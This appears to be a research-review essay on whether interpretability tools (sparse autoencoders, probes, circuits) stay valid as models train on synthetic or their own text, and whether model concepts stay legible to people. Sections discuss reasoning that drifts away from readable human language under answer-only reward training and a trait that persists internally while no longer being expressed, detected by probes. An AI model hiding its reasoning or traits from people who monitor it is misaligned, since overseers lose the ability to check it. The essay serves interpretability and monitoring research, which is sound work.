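How much of the work on a teacher a researcher can reuse seems to depend heavily on whether the student started from the teacher's weights. If it did, the teacher's labels and circuits are a good first guess, and the teacher's dictionary may partly work once the researcher matches the layers and adjusts the feature strengths. The researcher still needs to test each circuit separately, since DistilGPT2 kept one of its teacher's circuits and lost another.

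The case for reuse is much weaker when the student starts from random weights and learns only from its teacher's text. The theorem gives some reason to expect final-layer probes to transfer after a linear translation, at least for distinctions that often affect the next word. Labels for rarer distinctions are less safe to reuse, because the student can match nearly everything the teacher writes without learning those distinctions. There is little reason to expect the student to inherit the teacher's circuits. It may still develop some of the same ones, as models do with induction circuits, but that would be due to convergence, and a web-trained model would be an equally good guide to them. Reusing the method is the safest option, because an SAE trained afresh on the student doesn't depend on the teacher.

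None of these studies made the comparison needed to answer this question for synthetic data. That comparison requires two students of the same size as the teacher, both trained from random weights, one on the teacher's text and the other on human text. If the first student shared more of the teacher's features and circuits than the second did, the extra similarity would be inherited from the teacher.

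## Do interpretability tools survive repeated training on a model's own text?

Old interpretability tools should be more likely to work when a model keeps its predecessor's weights than when a student starts from random ones. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues at Ohio State University tested how well SAEs keep working when a model trains only on its own text. They trained SAEs on two open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then put the models through five generations of this training and checked the SAEs after each one.

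### Five generations beside a control

In each generation, the model wrote about 5.1 million tokens without a prompt, sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely words. The researchers then trained the model on this text for one pass, and the resulting model wrote the text for the next generation.

To separate the effect of synthetic text from that of further training, the researchers gave a control lineage the same starting model, settings and number of tokens, but trained it on fresh slices of the Pile. They defined *damage* at generation $t$ as the difference between the two lineages:

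$$\text{damage}_t = s\,\big(m_t^{\text{real}} - m_t^{\text{synthetic}}\big).$$

Here $m$ is any measure of quality, and $s$ is $+1$ if higher values are better and $-1$ if lower values are better. Positive damage means the synthetic lineage did worse than it would have after an equal amount of training on real text.

Pythia's perplexity on held-out real text rose from 23 to roughly 30 in the control lineage, so synthetic text doesn't account for all of the increase in the synthetic lineage. By generation 5, the synthetic lineage's perplexity was about 64, which is 2.13 times the control's and about 2.75 times the starting model's. Gemma's control improved with training, and its synthetic lineage ended at 1.46 times the control's perplexity.

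### How the old dictionaries fared

Gupte and colleagues first applied the original SAEs unchanged to every later model. At layer 8 of 12 in Pythia, the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations got worse and worse relative to the control, and the number of active entries per token also got worse. This happened with three dictionary sizes and three SAE designs. The largest dictionary, with about 65,000 entries, deteriorated most.

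In Gemma, the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12, and large and growing at layer 19. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly track the structure of text, which human and machine writing share, while later layers track meaning and context. A simpler explanation may be that small changes throughout the network add up, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers computed. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either is a problem for researchers who study late layers, where many of the more abstract features are.

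Laubrock found a similar difference between positions in a text when comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Probes that detect machine-written text transferred with little loss at the text's tokens, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

The Ohio State researchers then fine-tuned the original SAE on each later model's activations. This removed most of the damage to reconstruction in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma, even at layer 19. A smaller gap remained in the number of active entries.

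### What a stale dictionary costs

A simplified, linear autoencoder shows why fine-tuning could help so much. Suppose it rebuilds each activation vector $h$ from $k$ fixed directions at right angles to one another. Let $P$ be the projection onto these directions and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. With the activations centred on zero, the average reconstruction error is

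$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Ph \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma).$$

The first term is the total variance and the second is the part that the chosen directions capture. The best dictionary therefore uses the $k$ directions with the most variance. Let $P_0$ be the best projection for the original model and $P_t$ the best for generation $t$. Keeping the old dictionary costs

$$S_t = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0.$$

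The cost can't be negative, because no other choice of $k$ directions captures more of generation $t$'s variance than $P_t$.

For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary can hold only one direction. The original dictionary uses the axis with variance 9, leaving an error of 1. Training then turns both axes by an angle $\theta$. The old direction now captures $9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$ of the total variance of 10, so the error is $1 + 8\sin^2\theta$.

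| Turn | Error with the old direction | Error after refitting | Variance the old direction explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 10° | 1.24 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 30° | 3.00 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 90° | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

If the control lineage turned by 10° and the synthetic one by 30°, the damage would be $3.00 - 1.24 = 1.76$ with the old dictionary and zero after refitting. This is roughly the pattern in the experiment.

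With more dimensions, Gupte and colleagues prove that

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert \sin\Theta \rVert^2 \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert \sin\Theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along generation $t$'s main axes, from largest to smallest, and $\Theta$ contains the angles between the old and new sets of directions. In the two-dimensional example, both multipliers are 8.

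A dictionary can still fit when only the variance changes. For example, if the variance grew by the same amount in every direction, the best directions would stay the same. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) proposes a theory in which repeated training concentrates the variance in one direction. In the simplest version, the axes don't rotate, so an old linear dictionary could still fit a lineage that had lost much of its variety.

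Probes can also work less well after a model is trained further. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning, in which it trained on its own answers to coding problems according to how well they scored. A probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The rest may mean that the information had become harder to read, but the comparison can't show whether information was lost or only rearranged.

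### Readable information in scattered features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its individual entries have become less useful. Gupte and colleagues tested the entries on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. For each task, they selected the one, two or five entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They trained a probe on those entries alone and another on the whole dictionary.

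In Pythia, probes on the whole SAE dictionary worked about as well in the synthetic lineage as in the control. Probes on a few entries did worse with each generation, especially probes on a single entry, and fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this. The information was still in the dictionary, but a researcher looking for one feature that identifies nurses would have found a less reliable one.

A change of basis shows how this is possible. Let the columns of $W$ be the linear dictionary's directions and let $Q$ be any rotation of them. The rotated dictionary $W' = WQ$ gives exactly the same reconstructions, because

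$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

but the strengths of its entries change from $z$ to $z' = Q^\top z$.

Suppose $z_1$ is $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, while $z_2$ is $+1$ for a book and $-1$ for a film. All four combinations are equally common. Turning the two directions by 45° gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

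The entry $z_1'$ is now high for positive book reviews, low for negative film reviews, and zero for the other two kinds. A probe for positive reviews that uses only $z_1'$ is right at most 75% of the time, whereas one that used $z_1$ was always right. A probe that uses both $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ is also always right, because $z_1 = (z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2}$.

A real SAE can't rotate its entries so freely, because it is trained to use few of them at once. The algebra therefore shows that good reconstruction and scattered features can occur together, but not that they will. In Gemma, this combination mostly didn't occur. Probes on a few entries got worse at layer 12, but fine-tuning the SAE largely repaired them. Results at layer 5 stayed stable, and those at layer 19 fluctuated without a clear trend.

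Switching off entries also gave mixed results. In one test, the researchers trained a probe for profession on biased biographies, for instance with only male professors and female nurses. They switched off the entries most tied to gender, which should make the probe rely more on profession. This generally worked less well in Pythia's synthetic lineage than in its control, and fine-tuning did not consistently help. Gemma showed similar damage in later generations, though fine-tuning reduced it. The researchers found no consistent damage in either model on a second test, which measured whether switching off the entries for one class harmed only that class's probe.

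Gemma may have held up better because it is larger, but it may also have changed less during training, since the researchers used a lower learning rate and a number format that can round very small updates to zero.

### What the results mean for transfer

| What might transfer | Evidence from the five generations |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | The old SAEs fitted progressively worse, except early in Gemma. Fine-tuning restored most of the reconstruction. |
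| Method | Adapted SAEs still worked, but single entries became less useful in Pythia. The researchers did not train new SAEs from scratch. |
| Label | No direct test. |
| Circuit | No direct test. |

The classification tasks don't test whether entries kept their labels, because the researchers selected the best entries again for each model. A probe could keep working even if a different entry had come to represent the concept. The tasks also used mostly human text, so they would probably have missed a good-wishes feature that had begun to fire at the end of machine-written exercises. The removal tests measured the effect on probes, not on the model's own predictions, so they don't establish anything about circuits.

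After five generations without human text, most of the tested information was still readable, and old SAEs needed only fine-tuning to reconstruct the activations well. These results give some support to the view that findings transfer, but they aren't evidence that models converge on shared representations. Both lineages started with the same pretrained weights, so what they still had in common may simply have been left over from those weights.

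The results also support the opposing view less than they first appear to. A model trained on its own text, sampled at a temperature of 1, has no new generator to converge on, so the drift probably came mostly from small samples and imperfect training. This supports the worry that errors accumulate over generations more than the claim that models converge on whatever generates their data.

### Would other lineages drift as much?

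Random drift should be slower in a real lineage. K2-Horizon trained on about four million times as many tokens as each generation in this experiment. Developers also keep human text in the training data, which further limits drift. But they often train a new model from random weights, in which case an old dictionary may not fit even the first successor.

The experiment used two fairly small models and only one training run per lineage. Its error bars show how much the results varied when the researchers repeated the SAE fine-tuning, not how much they would vary between lineages. Some of the damage might also have come from reusing the same random draws in every generation. *Break Step* (2026) found that this makes some models quickly lose variety in their vocabulary, and that all seven affected models kept their variety when the draws were independent. Gupte and colleagues list a single random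 seed but don't say whether the draws repeated.

Adding a checker might not have prevented the damage. Song and colleagues trained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written, and every model ended below its starting score, even when a filter kept only programs that compiled. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this filter raised the share of training programs that passed an execution check from 33% to 90%, but the model kept only 23% of its original score on a standard programming test, compared with 11% without the filter. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so a stricter checker might have worked better. Song and colleagues also measured performance rather than activations.

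It may matter more whether each model starts from its predecessor's weights or from the same base model. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 generations of each. It used a separate encoder to convert the models' outputs into lists of 384 numbers, then measured how much these varied. Its figures imply that the typical variance per dimension fell to about two thirds of its original value with restarts, but to about 2% when the weights carried over. This measures the models' text, so the effect on their internal representations could be larger or smaller. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found a related difference in behaviour. Training a model to prefer its own outputs could reliably amplify a trait over many rounds, but not if the model restarted each time.

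A probe can keep working for quite a long time in a lineage where each student starts from a fresh copy of the original model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the owl experiment on subliminal learning to ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that student continue lists for the next fresh copy, and so on. Their probe measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that owl-loving teachers had moved. They took this direction from the teachers of two other lineages to avoid circularity.

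The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 56% in the first generation of students and 21% in the tenth. In the tenth generation, the probe's reading was still 58% of its value for the teachers. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the probe stayed positive on all 20 test prompts.

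A decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings, so a positive reading alone doesn't prove that a model prefers owls. A better test was to add the students' own change in activations to the original model. This made it mention owls in 19% of its answers without the system prompt, while changes from two control lineages had no such effect. The conditions favoured the probe, though. Every student started from the same weights, and the researchers had chosen two of the three lineages because many of their teachers' number lists passed the filter.

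### Silent collapse and early warning

If internal changes appear before a model's performance suffers, developers might be able to use them as a warning. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, argues that they can. The main experiment trained small transformers on simple children's stories, replacing the human text with the models' own over the first few generations. It tracked the entropy of the models' predictions, which is low when they are confident about the next word, and a measure of representation drift:

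$$\text{drift}_g = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_g - \bar{h}_{g-1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{h}_{g-1} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}_g$ is the activation vector near the end of the network in generation $g$, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts. Zhang also smoothed the result over several generations.

This drift measures how much a model changes from one generation to the next, not how far it has moved from the original. Zhang treats *falling* drift as a warning sign, but it could also mean that a healthy model has stabilized. Averaging also hides many changes. If the activations for "get well soon" and "sort this list" swapped places, the average would stay the same and the drift would be zero, but a probe for good wishes would misclassify both.

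The evidence for early warning comes mostly from entropy. Zhang dated the start of hidden collapse to the first generation in which entropy fell below half its original value, using drift only where entropy was ambiguous. Visible collapse began when perplexity rose permanently above five times its lowest value. Across five runs, the median onset was generation 4 for hidden collapse and generation 6 for visible collapse. Zhang reports that hidden collapse came first in every run, but the published quartiles (4 to 6 for hidden, 6 to 6 for visible) imply at least one exception.

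The high threshold for visible collapse also makes the warning look earlier than it is. In a separate GPT-2 run, for which Zhang gives entropy and perplexity but not drift, entropy first fell below half its original value in generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed the fivefold threshold. But perplexity had already risen from a low of 23 to 50 by generation 4, so an ordinary performance test would have detected the problem just as soon.

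The entropy threshold can also give a false alarm. When Zhang mixed 10% real text into GPT-2's training data, entropy fell below half its original value in generations 2 and 3 and then recovered. Perplexity never rose above 34 and ended at about 30, close to where it had started.

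## Would the concepts stay legible to people?

A lineage of models could keep the same features for many generations and still be hard to interpret, because models can share a concept that no person recognises. A feature is human-legible if people can name the concept it tracks and check the name against examples. Convergence and human-compatibility are also separate claims in the natural abstraction hypothesis.

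Suppose two models train on web pages that NVIDIA rephrased with its five prompts, and both develop a feature for text produced by one of those prompts. Researchers could easily match the two features. But someone who didn't know about the prompts would see only passages with a vaguely similar format, and might never label the feature correctly.

Concepts can also stay legible to people when two models' geometries differ. For example, if the directions for "good wishes" and "illness" are 60° apart in one model and 90° apart in another, an SAE trained on one model may fit the other badly, but a person could still label both features in both models. A laboratory that trains a new SAE for every model would therefore lose very little.

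Evidence from vision models suggests that representations can become more similar without becoming easier for people to understand. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models had more similar representations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports large experiments in which people found individual units no easier to understand in larger models. More training data didn't help, nor did a different architecture or training scheme. These experiments tested single units, so SAE features might give a different result.

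### What keeps synthetic text close to human concepts

People still influence most synthetic text. When a model rephrases a page about glaciers, a person has already chosen the subject and drawn the distinctions, such as the one between a glacier and an ice sheet. Human-written prompts have a similar effect. This influence weakens as the generator writes more from each source. SYNTH has about 1.3 million tokens for each of its source articles, so much of its detail must come from the generator. The influence also weakens when a model wrote the source, as with the mathematical reasoning that the K2 Team turned into dialogues.

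A teacher model that learned from human writing passes on the ordinary meanings of words. If it writes "promise" in the contexts where people do, its student model will probably learn the ordinary concept. Without fresh human text, though, small shifts in usage can accumulate. Reinforcement learning may also change how a teacher uses words before it writes anything for a student.

People who use models and grade their answers help keep the text readable, because they tend to reject what they can't follow. This pressure disappears if other models do the grading, or if only software reads the text, as with many messages between agents. Human graders also see only the text, not the model's internal features, so a model could write clearly while relying on concepts they wouldn't recognise.

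What people care about also affects whether the concepts stay legible. A model that gives useful advice about wilting houseplants has to distinguish dry soil from rotten roots, whether people or models wrote its training text. This influence would be weaker if most training text came from tasks that concern only machines, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre, or if users checked only whether a result worked.

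All four influences are plausible, but the case for them rests on how developers produce synthetic text, not on measurements of features.

### Reasoning that earns a reward only for its answer

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. The model writes out its reasoning first, and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read it. Developers can then train other models on that reasoning.

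Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far this can move a model from human language. For a prompt $x$, let $P(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ the model's. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

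Rewarding only the answer provably puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of texts does limit it. That limit depends on how far the texts are from human language, so it does little to protect a student model trained on reasoning that has already drifted.

Another of their theorems is more worrying at first sight. It shows that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more drift as models improve. But their definition also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people who reason correctly still write down the wrong answer 10% of the time, while a model copies their reasoning exactly and makes this slip with probability $q$. Its drift is

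$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{1-q} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{q}.$$

This is about 1.5 bits when $q$ is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, even though the reasoning stays just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a question most people get wrong, a correct answer after typical human reasoning would mean that the reasoning had changed meaning. That is a fair point about very hard questions, but the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning has to become unreadable.

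Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using either answer-only rewards or supervised training on worked solutions. Three other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer. In the table, a negative gap means the reasoning was harder to follow after answer-only training than after supervised training. "Sibling runs" are models trained in the same way from a different random seed.

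| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after answer-only training | Gap for other models | Gap for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Even sibling runs had trouble following it, which suggests that each run's reasoning changed in a different way. That would hurt both legibility and transfer between models. But the link to new tasks is based on three models and one dataset, and the readers were small models, not people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies define legibility inconsistently, with some using human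 readers and others an AI judge.

Drift can also be hard to notice. One of the trained Llama models referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Each word is familiar, but a researcher who read the phrase literally would mislabel the corresponding feature.

It is unclear how much performance developers would have to give up to keep reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made reasoning more readable but reduced performance. But in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), an additional reward made reasoning easier to verify and more important to the model's answer without reducing accuracy. So developers can probably avoid some of the drift without losing much performance.

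### Training inputs that nobody can read

A developer could also optimise training data directly for its effect on a model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, tested this on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input:

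1. Start with the embeddings of ordinary web passages.
2. Work out the direction in which training on these inputs would change the model.
3. Estimate whether a small step in that direction would lower the model's loss on a set of reference texts.
4. Adjust the embeddings to make the step more helpful, and repeat.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the adjusted embeddings to predict the next tokens of the original, readable passages. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on the unchanged passages, on random vectors, and on inputs from GRADMM, an earlier method that matches the gradients of real data. The table shows scores for Qwen3 models with 200 passages, averaged over three runs except in the first row.

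| Inputs | General knowledge, 8B | Mathematics, 8B | Programming, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.9 | 91.9 | 59.6 | 93.9 |
| Random vectors | 71.8 | 87.9 | 55.2 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary text | 77.0 | 93.9 | 61.8 | 95.9 |
| GRADMM | 77.4 | 93.6 | 62.2 | 96.3 |
| Optimised inputs | 78.1 | 93.8 | 63.0 | 97.1 |

The optimised inputs worked about as well as ordinary text and sometimes slightly better. The random vectors made the models worse, so the readable targets alone can't explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues converted one optimised example into tokens, they got a jumble of word fragments, code and several writing systems. The original was a problem about how long a boy watches television, and a few relevant words, such as "Saturdays" and "tv", remained. The conversion discards information, so the jumble doesn't show everything the vectors contained.

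This is limited evidence about pretraining. The models had already learned their concepts from large amounts of text, and the fine-tuning used at most about 410,000 tokens. Ordinary web passages also raised scores in mathematics and programming, which suggests fine-tuning mostly helped the models use abilities they already had. A model with random weights has no such abilities, so its responses would be a poor guide for optimising the inputs.

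The inputs were also vectors fitted to one model, not text that a developer could give to any student, and Zhang and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work. They measured scores, not features, so the models' concepts may have stayed as legible as before. Still, the experiment shows that training inputs can be useful without being readable. A developer who selected data only for its effect on scores would have no particular reason to keep it readable.

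### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Self-play gave AlphaZero no human examples, so human games can't explain any concepts it shares with chess players.

AlphaZero shares many concepts with human chess players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for concepts such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many of the probes worked well on the trained network but poorly on one with random weights. The relative values of the pieces, estimated from the network's evaluations of positions, also approached those that players commonly use. This is good evidence that people and machines can arrive at the same concepts independently, at least when they play the same game.

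But the match was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they extracted from AlphaZero's later layers. A probe for one standard measure of threats improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Separate training runs also led to different preferences. In one well-known opening, two of four runs chose one reply about 90% of the time, while the other two strongly preferred another that many players consider equally good.

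*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for six strategic concepts were up to 85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate in deep ones. The paper calls the deeper representations alien. A less dramatic explanation is that the last layers mainly need to represent which move to make, and can drop the concepts that led to it.

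People might still be able to learn unexplained patterns, which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that were consistently stronger along the moves it chose than along worse moves it had considered. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to play similar positions better, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent these directions consistently better than human games did.

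Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
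| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

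The players' performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, the published gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group, so the players may have improved simply by learning to look for stranger moves.

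Even so, the study illustrates the difference between unfamiliar and unlearnable concepts. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them, yet the players seem to have learned to use some of them from examples. A researcher who can't label a feature should therefore try to learn it before calling it illegible. The players didn't improve on five of the concepts, but they had only a few puzzles and limited time for each, so this isn't good evidence that those concepts are unlearnable.

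The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had selected the most teachable ones. It also tested some of the best chess players in the world. If only a few experts can learn a concept, it will be much less useful for monitoring a deployed model.

### Similarity to brains and human judgements

Other studies compare models' activations with human brain activity. Researchers typically give a model the same story that people read or hear in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. They then fit a linear map from the model's activations to the scans and test how well the map predicts new scans.

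López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis. The results on model size are more mixed. Antonello and others found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But when Lin and others compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A larger model gives the linear map from model activations to brain activity more inputs, so it can score better without being more like a brain. Hosseini and others found that models trained on 100 million words already came close to the best scores, so further scaling may add little.

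None of the models in the review is known to have been trained mainly on synthetic text. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on other models' outputs, but only after pretraining on mostly human text. The closest case is probably Microsoft's Phi-2, whose training data combined synthetic text with filtered web pages. But the study that included it examined how earlier words influence a model's predictions and didn't test the effect of different training data.

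Evidence from human judgements has the same gap. Huh and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with human perception, but those models had learned from human text. Lomasov and colleagues also cite a finding by Shani and others that people and language models compress information differently.

Even a strong match with brain activity would not make a model's features legible. The linear map used to measure the match can combine thousands of activations, none of which has a clear meaning on its own, and people can't name most of what their own brains represent.

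### A blind test of legibility

Researchers could measure legibility more directly by testing whether people can tell what individual features respond to. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a way to do this without labels. A person sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Outsiders might do worse.

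To apply this to synthetic data, researchers could train two models from random weights with the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of text. One would train on human text and the other on text written by a teacher model about the same subjects. The researchers would repeat this with several random seeds, train SAEs with identical settings on all the models, and sample features that fire about equally often. A late generation from a closed lineage would be a useful third case.

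The raters should be people outside the project who don't know which model a feature came from. The passages should come from one pool, half written by people and half by machines. Otherwise, the style of the passages might reveal the model, or the raters might see the good-wishes feature only on human letters and miss that it also responds to coding exercises. Because repeated training can spread information over several SAE entries, the raters should judge small groups of features as well as single ones.

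After the odd-one-out test, one person would name each feature and another would use the name to predict which new passages activate it. If a feature fails, the raters could study more examples and try again, as the grandmasters did. A comparison group would study examples of unrelated features, which would show whether the raters had learned the concept or just become better at the test.

The test would need roughly 400 features per model to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, if scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 25 points. Language models could help screen the features, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in the original study correlated at 0.84 with the human ones. But they shouldn't replace the human raters, because a language model might recognise a pattern in machine-written text that means nothing to a person.
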